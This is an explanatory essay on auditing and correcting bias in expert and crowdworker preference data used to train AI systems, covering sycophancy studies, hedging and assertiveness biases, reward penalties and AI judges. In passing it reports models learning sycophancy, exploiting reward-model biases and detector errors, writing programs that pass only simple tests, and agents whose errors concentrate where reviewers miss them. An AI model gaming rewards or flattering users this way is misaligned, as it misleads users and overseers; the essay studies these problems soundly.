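In other fields, the available outcome may be a worse guide to the right decision than the expert's judgement. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studied hotlines that receive reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether a social worker should visit the family. Existing systems help by predicting whether the authorities will eventually remove the child from the home, but many children at risk need some other kind of help. An audit that compared call workers' decisions with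 removals would count a worker as mistaken for sending help to a family that then stayed together.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from experts where they agree and from outcomes elsewhere. Usually only one call worker handles each report, so agreement has to be inferred:

1. Train a model to predict the call workers' decisions.
2. Find the cases where it is nearly certain what a call worker would decide.
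3. For each of these, estimate how much the prediction depends on any one worker's past decisions. If it depends on only one or two people, discard it, because it may reflect a personal habit.
4. In the cases that remain, train the final system on the experts' decision. In all others, train it on the recorded outcome.

On hotline data, this made the system significantly more precise at identifying high-risk cases that removals fail to capture. It can also help with the worst form of the selective labels problem, where experts never investigate a certain kind of case. No outcomes exist for such cases, and randomly assigning them to different experts doesn't help because every expert makes the same choice.

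The method is sound only if agreement among experts is a sign that they are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may be consistent because they share a false belief or a bias, and that the data alone cannot show whether this is the case. For example, if nearly all the emergency doctors send home a certain kind of high-risk patient who has no chest pain, their agreement would be treated as knowledge and the system would learn to do the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the experts' decisions fall more heavily on some demographic groups, but they do not regard this as conclusive. A difference between groups may reflect a real difference in risk, and the check might miss a bias unrelated to demography, such as the one about chest pain.

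Outcomes and agreement among experts can be wrong in different ways, so comparing them is useful where both exist. If experts agree that a group of patients is safe and those patients then die at a high rate, the outcome should override their agreement. But in the hotline case, a child staying at home is only weak evidence that the call worker was wrong to send someone.

### Outcomes that come late or never

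The heart attack audit needed 30 days of follow-up for most of its results and a year for the rest. Some expert work takes far longer to prove right or wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. A survey of physicists in 1880 would have found strong agreement that it existed, and they gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905.

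The paper mainly concerns safety research by AI agents, where reviewers must decide, for example, how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a system's behaviour in the world. In most sciences, later results correct mistaken judgements of this kind, though less reliably where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology. Here the decisive outcome would be a system doing serious harm after its release, and nobody can wait for that to score the reviewers. The outcome labels would also be selective, because nobody learns whether a system that reviewers blocked would have behaved well.

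Reviewers' records on older work may also overstate how well they will catch errors in an AI agent's work. The paper argues that training on human approval concentrates an agent's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A reviewer who spots 90% of the flaws in her colleagues' papers could do much worse on papers from a system trained to satisfy reviewers like her.

The paper suggests two stand-ins with known answers. One is a task that specialists can check but non-specialists find hard, so the specialists' verdict serves as the outcome. The other is a finished research project whose results appeared too late for the AI system to have learned them in training. The paper proposes both for testing AI agents and methods of supervising them, but a developer could also use finished projects to audit human experts. She could show reviewers each project's plan and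 early data, ask how likely its main claim is to hold up, and compare their answers with what the researchers eventually found.

The specialists' verdict cannot reveal a bias they all share. Comparing reviewers' decisions on finished projects with the outcomes can, provided the reviewers do not already know those outcomes. But finished projects, like other seed questions, have known answers, and the most important questions here are still open.

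## Finding what raters reward in a finished set of preferences

Developers rarely learn what happened because a rater chose one chatbot answer over another, so preference data usually lack outcomes like those in the hospital and court audits. The raters may also have left by the time a developer starts to worry about bias, which rules out seed questions and repeats. The developer can still search the finished dataset for what the preferred outputs have in common.

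### A regression on the differences between outputs

The audit has four steps:

1. List the features that might sway a rater, such as length, certainty of wording, agreement with the user, and correctness.
2. For each pair, record which output has more of each feature: +1 for output A, −1 for output B, and 0 if they are level.
3. Fit a logistic regression of the choices on these differences, which gives each feature a weight.
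4. Read the weights together with their margins of error.

The fitted formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)))

where each d is the recorded difference on one feature and each w is its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with β at 1 and a weighted sum of features in place of the reward. A weight of zero means that the feature doesn't help to predict the choice. A weight of 0.62 on "unhedged" means that the unhedged answer wins 65% of the pairs that are level on everything else.

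Correctness has to be one of the features, because writers who hedge may also know less, as with Zhou and colleagues' counts. Suppose that unhedged answers in a dataset are correct 80% of the time and hedged ones 50%, and that raters don't care about hedging. When exactly one answer in a pair is correct, they choose it 80% of the time. When both are correct or both are wrong, they choose at random. If the two answers' errors are independent, raters will still choose an unhedged answer over a hedged one 59% of the time. An auditor who left out correctness would report a bias against hedging that no rater has. If the hedged answers were more accurate, the same omission could hide a real bias against hedging.

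The simplest remedy is to keep only pairs in which a checker finds both answers equally correct. Suppose there are 200 such pairs, and raters chose the unhedged answer in 130 of them. That is 65%, with a standard error of about 3.4 points and a 95% interval of about 58 to 72%. An even split is well outside that interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the preference.

These pairs are worth dividing further by whether the answers are correct. Raters may reasonably mark down a hedge when both answers are right and the evidence is strong, because the hedge is then a small fault. A preference for the unhedged answer is much harder to defend when both are wrong, because the hedged answer at least gave the reader some warning.

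The misleading 59% still matters for training, because a reward model that can't tell which answers are correct may learn from it to reward unhedged wording, whatever the raters intended. The developer therefore needs the weight estimated without controlling for correctness to predict what a reward model could learn, and the weight estimated with that control to judge the raters.

### Agreement with the user

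Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used such a regression to investigate why chat assistants tell users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic that records the preferences of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. They used the language model GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features (24 according to the paper's appendix), such as which was more truthful, more polite or better supported. Two of the features were about which response agreed better with beliefs the user had stated or implied.

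The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs it had not seen. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, predicted about 72%. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but the effects add up. Under the formula, a response with four advantages, each of which would on its own raise its chance from 50% to 56%, would win about 72% of the time.

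Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. Because the regression included truthfulness as a feature, the weight on agreement should not simply reflect agreeable answers that happened to be right. However, GPT-4 decided which response was more truthful, and where it misjudged, the other weights could have included some of the effect of correctness. Sharma and colleagues checked labels by hand and found similar results when Claude 2 did the labelling instead.

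They also refitted the regression six times, each time leaving out a random sixth of the data, and then removed features to see how much the other weights changed. Agreement remained among the most predictive features throughout, although authoritativeness was more predictive in some of these runs. That result is directly relevant to overconfidence, but the weight on authoritativeness reflects tone as well as certainty, because the question given to GPT-4 described authoritative responses as confident, commanding or forceful, and possibly lacking nuance.

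In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used pairs in which the correct answer was known. They collected 266 common misconceptions and produced two responses to a user who believed each one. One response corrected the user and explained the mistake, and the other argued persuasively that the user was right. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. These raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their errors. They seem to have been unable to tell which answer was true. Specialists should have this problem less often in their own field.

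### Errors that assertive wording hides

The correctness labels in an audit often come from raters too, and the same bias can affect them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models.

In one study, researchers asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in 900 texts, and another group to rate the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5. They then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score, using a lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors, and misreporting what was in the request, lowered it much less. Since different people did the two tasks, the low weight on factual errors could mean that the quality raters didn't mind them,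 that they didn't notice them, or that the first group had marked them badly.

There was evidence that crowdworkers marked errors wrongly. They marked more factual errors in texts that answered a different request, although that makes a text irrelevant but not false. They also rated these texts below the ones they were paired with more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters' overall impression of a text influences how they judge each type of error.

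In the main experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 texts, and the researchers marked a sample of 300 for each type of error as a better estimate of the truth.

The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers marked more errors in the cautious texts than in the ordinary ones. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, though this doesn't show which caused the other.

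Hosking and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their own markings are not strictly unbiased. Cautious instructions also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of the main comparison and report that including them did not significantly change the conclusions.

An audit that controls for correctness using raters' own error labels will tend to understate a bias towards assertive wording. Raters will label some assertive answers correct despite their errors, so the regression will attribute those answers' wins to correctness and give assertiveness too little weight. It is better to establish correctness from records or calculations, or to have specialists check each claim after someone has rewritten it in neutral wording.

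Both of these 2023 papers studied crowdworkers and obsolete models. Their study designs are still useful, but their numbers are a poor guide to how a panel of physicians would judge current systems.

### Discovering features without a list

A regression can only give weights to features that someone thought to include. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a method that finds the features first:

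1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a program subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. This restriction encourages each feature to capture one recognisable contrast, such as the use of emojis.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the contrast in a phrase. Another model applies that phrase to 300 other pairs. If its verdicts don't correlate significantly with the feature, the researchers discard it. On average, about 20 of the 32 features survived.
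3. A logistic regression estimates how well each surviving feature predicts raters' choices, with length held fixed.

The first two steps show which preferences a dataset can measure, and they need no ratings, so a developer can run them before paying for any. If both answers in every pair sound equally certain, raters' choices can't show whether they like certainty. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose raters had the same instructions to discuss their values. In PRISM, which samples answers from 21 models, the answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four answers intended to reflect diverse values, the answers differed more in content.

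Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets. Several of the features they found concern confidence or a willingness to answer:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in percentage points | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
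| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |

The Reddit dataset uses votes on comments, and LMArena is a site where users compare two models' answers. These raters don't share one attitude to confidence. PRISM's raters disliked firm opinions on contentious subjects, but they also disliked a refusal to take any position. Other features also had opposite effects in different datasets. Jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A developer therefore can't assume that a weight from a public dataset applies to a panel of experts.

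The HH-RLHF result looks like the aversion to hedging that Zhou and colleagues found in their counts, and Movva and colleagues connect the two. But the feature combines hedging with evasion. "Probably viral, but see a doctor if the fever lasts" is an uncertain answer, while "I don't understand what you mean" is a useless one, and raters who penalise the second may have nothing against the first. An auditor who found this feature in expert data would need to read the pairs and then test hedging separately.

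The method passed several checks. Some raters in Community Alignment had written why they chose a response, and a language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in the same pair of responses. At least one active feature matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers also judged 47 of the most predictive features. By their median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful.

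Other methods use language models from the start. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which a model proposes after reading individual pairs. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own and found that 28 of its 50 principles significantly predicted choices, against 43 of their 50 features. They designed the comparison themselves, but they also reported that each method identified preferences the other missed. The principles tended to be broad, and none captured LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers over refusals.

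### Reading a discovered weight

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might largely determine which answers raters choose, and text embeddings probably don't represent it. This avoids having to control for correctness, but excludes much of the work developers hire experts to do. Anyone using the method on medical or legal comparisons would need correctness labels from another source.

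Movva and colleagues compared the features' predictions with those of a reward model trained on the same choices, measuring how far each improved on guessing. On LMArena, the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement, but on HH-RLHF only 30%. Even on the questions the researchers kept, then, the features missed most of what the reward model learned from HH-RLHF. The missing part could have been how well the answer fit the question, which would be harmless, or it could have been another bias.

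A large weight can also be easy to misread. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability did 34 percentage points worse. Judging by the examples, raters seem to have rejected these responses because they were off the subject. When one user wanted help building a first website, the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Indifference to the environment seems less likely, since 75% of these raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn from these preferences to mark down sustainability for users who ask about it.

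### Features that occur together

When two features nearly always occur together, the data can't show which one raters reward. Suppose 400 pairs of equally correct answers each contain one hedged and one unhedged answer, and the unhedged answer is longer in 380 of them. Only the other 20 pairs can separate a preference for certainty from one for length. If the unhedged answer wins 13 of those 20, its win rate is 65% again, but the 95% interval now runs from about 44 to 86%. More data of the same kind would narrow that interval slowly, since only one new pair in twenty would be informative. Writing new pairs that differ only in the hedge and asking raters to judge them is more efficient.

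Sharma and colleagues could not reliably estimate separate weights for their two agreement features because users' stated and implied beliefs overlap so much. They reported the combined effect instead. Movva and colleagues control for length but otherwise estimate each feature's effect on its own, so one feature's weight may partly reflect the effect of another that often occurs with it.

Correlated features also make it hard to know whether a correction has worked. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed audit dataset can distinguish removing a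 bias from shifting it onto another feature, because the shift appears in the new outputs that training produces. A developer who finds that raters favour long answers should therefore also measure confidence before correcting for length.

### Missing rater identities

Many preference datasets don't record who made each choice, so a developer can't tell whether a bias is shared by all the raters or comes from a few. In the example with 200 pairs, suppose ten raters judged 20 pairs each. The 130 choices of the unhedged answer might come from all ten leaning slightly towards unhedged answers. They might also come from three raters who chose the unhedged answer every time, giving 60, and seven with no preference, giving about 70. In the second case, the developer could solve the problem by dealing with only those three raters.

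The margin of error also depends on how the effect is spread across raters. The interval of 58 to 72% treats the 200 choices as independent. If three raters produced the whole effect and the developer wants to know about raters in general, the sample is really ten people, and the interval widens to about 48 to 82%. That interval includes 50%, so the same total is no longer evidence of a general bias.

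Of the seven datasets, only Community Alignment had enough ratings per identified person for Movva and colleagues to study how raters differ. They fitted a model in which each rater has her own weight on a feature, drawn from a normal distribution, and estimated how much the weights varied. Raters disagreed most over whether answers should be paragraphs or lists. On average they favoured lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The weight on sustainability also varied with raters' country and politics, so the make-up of a panel can affect which biases an audit finds.

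### When a preference for style is legitimate

A preference for lists is hardly a mistake, since readers may find them easier to use. The same may be true of length, warmth or plain wording. The regression gives each of these a weight in the same form as the weight on flattery, so someone has to decide what the expert was trying to achieve before calling a weight a bias, as with the two doctors who made identical choices.

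Even with correctness held fixed, physicians who choose unhedged answers 65% of the time may do so for different reasons. They may overestimate how certain the medicine is, know that the evidence in those cases is strong, or believe that a long list of doubts would stop a patient from taking a treatment she needs. To test the first two explanations, the developer could have independent specialists rate how much certainty the evidence supports, without seeing either answer, and add that rating to the analysis. If the physicians prefer unhedged answers just as often when the evidence is weak, a sound reading of the evidence can't explain their choices. The developer would still have to ask them whether they meant to reassure the patient.

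## Re-weighting, correcting or discarding biased judgements

Suppose an audit shows that a panel of physicians prefers unhedged answers even when the evidence is weak, and that they were not trying to reassure anyone. The developer still has to train a system, and has roughly five options:

| Option | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the experts again under better conditions | The new judgement is still the expert's own | It costs money, and some biases survive a second look |
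| Give suspect judgements less weight | It is cheap and keeps the rest of the data | Someone has to recognise the suspect ones |
| Discard them | It is simple and easy to explain | It loses sound judgements, and fails if everyone shares the bias |
| Correct the reward | It works even after the raters have left | Training can exploit whatever the correction misses |
| Replace the raters | It avoids their bias altogether | The replacement has biases too |

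### Asking again, discarding and reversing

Asking again makes most sense when experts went wrong through haste or inattention. Two robotics papers show how to combine the old answers with the new ones. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a person demonstrates a task freely, then demonstrates it again with instructions to pay attention to particular features. The method assumes that the person wants the same thing both times, but gives each round its own rationality parameter for every feature. If the person ignored a feature in the first round, its parameter for that round is close to zero, and those demonstrations count as almost no evidence about that feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same idea to comparisons.

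The physicians could likewise judge the answers a second time, looking only at whether each answer's certainty fits the evidence. The developer would still use their original choices to learn their preferences about everything else. To do this, the developer has to guess what the physicians considered the first time, and a wrong guess would discard real information about what they want.

Discarding raters works when a few of them cause the bias, for example when three in ten always choose the unhedged answer. If all ten lean slightly towards that answer, dropping any three leaves the bias unchanged. Discarding raters for being inconsistent, rather than biased, can change a panel's verdicts without making them more accurate.

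An expert who is usually wrong can still be useful: if she gets 30% of yes-or-no questions right, reversing her answers makes them 70% accurate. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that learns from the results of past decisions how to combine experts' advice, and can count an expert's advice against the option she recommends. In simulations, the algorithm did better than methods that search for the single best expert, particularly when some experts were worse than chance. When all the experts beat chance, a simple average of their advice was close to the best possible.

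The algorithm needs the result of each decision, which developers with preference data rarely have. Even Abels and colleagues often lacked true answers for two of their three human datasets and substituted another person's answer, so those tests partly measure agreement between raters. Reversal also assumes that the expert is wrong in the same way throughout. If she errs only on rare diseases, reversing all her answers would make her correct ones wrong.

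### Lowering the weight of suspect choices

Horter and colleagues' method, which adjusts β for each comparison, lies between keeping a choice and discarding it. A language model estimates D, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k is how sharply β falls around it. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. The settings in the experiments were much steeper. In the larger study k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so β fell from 0.95 at a D of 0.3 to 0.05 at a D of 0.5. In the smaller study k was 100. In practice, the method comes close to keeping some choices and discarding the rest.

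D describes the expert's choice rather than the question. A statistician who answers the Linda problem correctly has resisted the bias it invites, so her choice should count in full. Horter and colleagues tested this on their smaller dataset. When D reflected only whether the situation invited bias, the trained system answered 9.4% of questions correctly, about the same as with standard training (9.9%). When D reflected only the response, the system answered 54.6% correctly.

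The paper's text calls β a weight, but its appendix gives the loss for each comparison as

−ln logistic(β × [r(chosen) − r(rejected)])

β is therefore inside the logistic function. A true loss weight would multiply the whole expression from outside. To see the difference, take one pair of answers with four labels. Three choose the biased answer, each with a β of 0.02, and one chooses the sound answer with a β of 0.95. A reward model that fits these labels as well as possible gives the following gaps:

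| Treatment of the four labels | Reward of the sound answer minus the biased one |
|---|---|
| β is 1 for all of them | −1.1 |
| β as a loss weight | +2.8 |
| β inside the logistic function | +3.6 |

Both versions reverse the result here. They differ more when the language model rates all four choices as equally suspect and gives each a β of 0.1. The gap stays at −1.1 if β is a loss weight, but becomes −11 if β is inside the logistic function. A low β inside the function represents a rater who chooses almost at random, and such a rater would be likely to pick the same answer three times in four only if that answer were far better. The formula therefore treats a biased rater as a noisy one, and can exaggerate her error. A short training run would probably stop well before the gap grew that large, because a low β also makes each training step smaller, as a loss weight would.

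This also explains why a single lower β for the whole dataset achieves little, since it rescales every reward without changing their ranking. Horter and colleagues tried fixed values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, as well as random values, and all failed. Their β also cannot fall below zero, so the method can ignore a biased choice but, unlike Abels and colleagues' algorithm, cannot count it as evidence for the other answer.

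### Results and what they depend on

The larger study trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 2,900 questions. Before this training, the model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each sound one | Standard method (β = 1) | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased labels outnumbered sound ones three to one, standard training almost eliminated sound answers. This is an extreme case of the amplification predicted by the reward-gap algebra. The adjusted version beat both standard training and the untrained model. Its score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, did not change significantly.

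The untrained model is a weak baseline, though. Each question had two options, so random guessing would score about 50%. Compared with that, 67.6% is a moderate success and 53.5% is hardly better than guessing. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, went from 45.8% to 60.0%.

The improvement depends heavily on whether the language model acting as judge recognises the bias. Suppose each question has three biased labels and one sound one, and the method keeps or drops labels outright based on the judge's decision. If the judge correctly identifies the biased answer on a share p of the questions about one bias, an average of p sound labels and 3(1 − p) biased labels survive per question. Sound labels are in the majority only if p is above 75%. With five biased labels to each sound one, p must be above 83%.

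The results fit this rough calculation. On the 21 biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the system scored over 80 percentage points higher than with standard training. On the four where the judge was less than 55% accurate, it scored at most one point higher. Horter and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that training with a poor judge did no worse than standard training. But standard training averaged 1.8%, so on those four biases the system probably chose the biased answer nearly every time and would have done better with no training.

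They also tested the method's tolerance for error by adding noise to the judge's scores until the judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. The average correct adjustment to β remained larger than the average mistaken one. But they only recalculated β and did not train new systems on the noisier scores. The comparison also does not account for how many adjustments were mistaken.

The experiment was easier than a developer's real task in several ways. Horter and colleagues planted the biases themselves, so they knew that one answer in each pair was biased. They had 20 labelled examples of each bias for correcting the judge in the larger study, and further questions with known answers for choosing k and θ. Every training question also had at least one sound label, which remained usable after the method removed the influence of the others. In a real dataset, a single expert often judges each pair,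 so if her choice is biased, removing its influence leaves the pair with no usable label.

The smaller study included overconfidence among its eight biases but had only 21 test questions, fewer than three per bias. The adjusted system scored 49.2% there, compared with 9 to 10% with standard training, though its 8.3-point lead over the untrained model could have been due to chance. The method is promising where a judge can reliably spot the error, but it has not yet been shown to find overconfidence in real physicians' preferences.

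### Correcting the reward

A developer can also leave the labels alone and change the reward that training uses. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such change that would stop training from making a system more sycophantic. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief:

λ = (1/η) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(ηr) over the agreeing answers the system gave before training, and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. "Smallest" means that, among all systems that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting system did, this penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

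If every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more than every correction, λ is 0.5. In the earlier example, where a few unusually charming agreeing answers earned the highest rewards, λ depends on η. At η = 1, training already reduces agreement, so λ is zero and the developer changes nothing. At η = 2, agreement would rise from 30% to 55% without a penalty, and a λ of about 0.53 keeps it at 30%. The penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy but does not remove what was there at the start.

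Calculating the penalty λ separately for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also give a version that uses one penalty for all false-belief prompts. They have not tested the correction in training, but they cite a 2024 result by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

The penalty requires a detector to classify whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. The detector could be a language model or a small model trained for the purpose. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply a belief without stating it, that soft endorsement looks much like neutrality, and that the model being trained may learn to exploit the detector's systematic errors.

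Even a fairly good detector can fail under strong training. Suppose agreeing answers earn 0.5 more than corrections, the system agrees 30% of the time at first, and η is 6. Without a penalty, it ends up agreeing 90% of the time. If a perfect detector is used to deduct 0.5 from every agreeing answer, the rate stays at 30%. If the detector misses one agreeing answer in five, the rate rises to 67%, and more than four-fifths of the agreeing answers are ones the detector misses.

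The same algebra would also work for a penalty on overconfident answers, but the detector would then have to identify which answers are doubtful. A developer with a detector that could do this for medical questions would have less need for physicians to judge the answers.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct the reward model from the inside. They studied five public reward models, all but one of them among the best available. When the correct answer began with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think"), the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five preferred the one without the hedge. Their correction has three steps:

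1. Give the reward model the same answers with and without a hedge, and record its activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the reward.
2. Subtract the average for plain answers from the average for hedged ones. The difference is a direction that represents hedging.
3. Remove the part of the activations that lies along this direction whenever the model scores an answer.

This reduced the bias in all five models without a significant loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark. The models also kept some useful sensitivity to expressed doubt, scoring the direct version higher on questions where they ranked the unhedged answers correctly and the hedged version higher where they ranked them wrongly. The developer needs a few example pairs and doesn't have to work out which raters or labels caused the problem.

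The method also worked for length and answer position, but not for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues suggest that sycophancy depends too much on context for one direction to capture it. A hedge has recognisable wording, but whether "yes, that's right" is sycophantic depends on what the user said and whether it was true.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Any such correction can have unwanted side effects. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a penalty on length made a small model more confident. They subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The model's confidence also became less informative. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carried more confidence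 than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

One likely reason is that hedges take up space. At the heaviest length penalty, a 12-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.96 points, so the system does better to leave it out unless including it raises the reward model's score by at least that much. The penalty applied to length rather than caution, but dropping the caution was often the easiest way to shorten an answer. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. It can happen whenever a reward model has learned biases that tend to occur together, because penalising one leaves the others in place for training to exploit. Substitution isn't inevitable, though. In the same runs, neither sycophancy nor accuracy on multiple-choice questions changed significantly.

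A correction can also look successful because the developer checks it on the wrong data. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing the link between reward and length. Across a whole set of answers, the method cut the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now penalised length. In three of them, the new bias was larger than the original. Fein and colleagues found a similar overcorrection in newer reward models whose makers had tried to remove a preference for long answers. Some of these models chose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one.

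None of 30 published works on such corrections reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it. Five showed the quality of results falling in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these, including Fein and colleagues' method, comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests. Fein and colleagues' method still improved results with four of the five reward models. A proof also shows that no fixed audit dataset can settle whether a correction works, because the same correction, with the same reward model and audit data, can succeed when training starts from one system and fail when it starts from another. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing a correction on at least two starting systems and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in what they write.

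### Replacing the raters

If the bias comes from people's preferences, a developer might use fewer of those preferences. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or other models.

Checkable rewards are the strongest alternative to human judgement where they exist. A proof checker's result does not depend on how confident a proof sounds. If a checkable reward favours bad answers, the check is badly designed, as when models learned to write programs that passed only simple tests, and a better check can fix the problem. But no program can check whether a physician's reply warned a patient enough without frightening him too much.

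Written rules have the advantage that anyone can read and dispute them. A rule such as "express only as much certainty as the evidence supports" would address overconfidence directly. But someone still has to determine what the evidence supports, and developers often give that job to another language model.

AI judges are improving but are not neutral. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same tests to seven language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text and so are cheap to run. Each judge compared two answers, one better than the other. The researchers then added a cue that should not matter, such as a fake citation or a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer. They counted a judge as biased on a test only if they were reasonably sure that the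 cue changed at least 5 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the prompt did.

All eight typed decision models were biased, on between three and eight of the twelve tests. Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Some of this drop may be reasonable, because both answers were correct and differed mainly in clarity, and an angry tone can make an explanation worse. All eight models also changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, which is harder to justify. The language models from 2026 were less biased and hardly ever changed verdicts after a swap. Lukassen and colleagues also found that good calibration did not protect a judge from bias, so a developer cannot rely on a calibration score to choose a judge.

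The most worrying evidence on overconfidence comes from earlier work cited in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), in which language models acting as judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that human raters were averse to hedging, though their counts did not separate the effect of a hedge from the quality of the answer. If the earlier work is right, replacing raters with AI judges could make a system more overconfident. Horter and colleagues' method would also have a problem, since a judge that penalises uncertainty might flag the physicians who chose the hedged answer.

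Letting the judge investigate for itself does not fully solve the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two AI judges that checked whether an agent had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but the one that had also seen a false report from a supposed expert deferred to that report and failed the agent.

Developers can correct AI judges too. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as miscalibration on a particular group of answers, such as those written by models from the judge's own family, and adjusts the judge's confidence on many groups at once. This reduced the judge's errors, including on groups the researchers had not specified. But the judge was predicting which answer a human evaluator would prefer, so the adjustment can remove biases specific to the judge but not those of the people it imitates.

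Mixing people and models may work better than using either alone. In *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), groups of only language models kept their members' most common bias, probably because the members were too alike. Groups that combined people and models, weighted by each member's strengths, did better than groups of only one kind. The task was judging news headlines, so the result may not extend to medicine or law. It suggests that a developer should look for a judge whose errors differ from the experts', even if that judge is no more accurate.

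### The paternalism objection

All of these corrections, except asking the expert again, replace what she said with what someone else thinks she should have said. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model determine the truth despite explicit feedback risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good answer for the Linda problem, but it is less convincing for something like risk aversion, which is often listed as a bias even though the cautious doctor would defend it.

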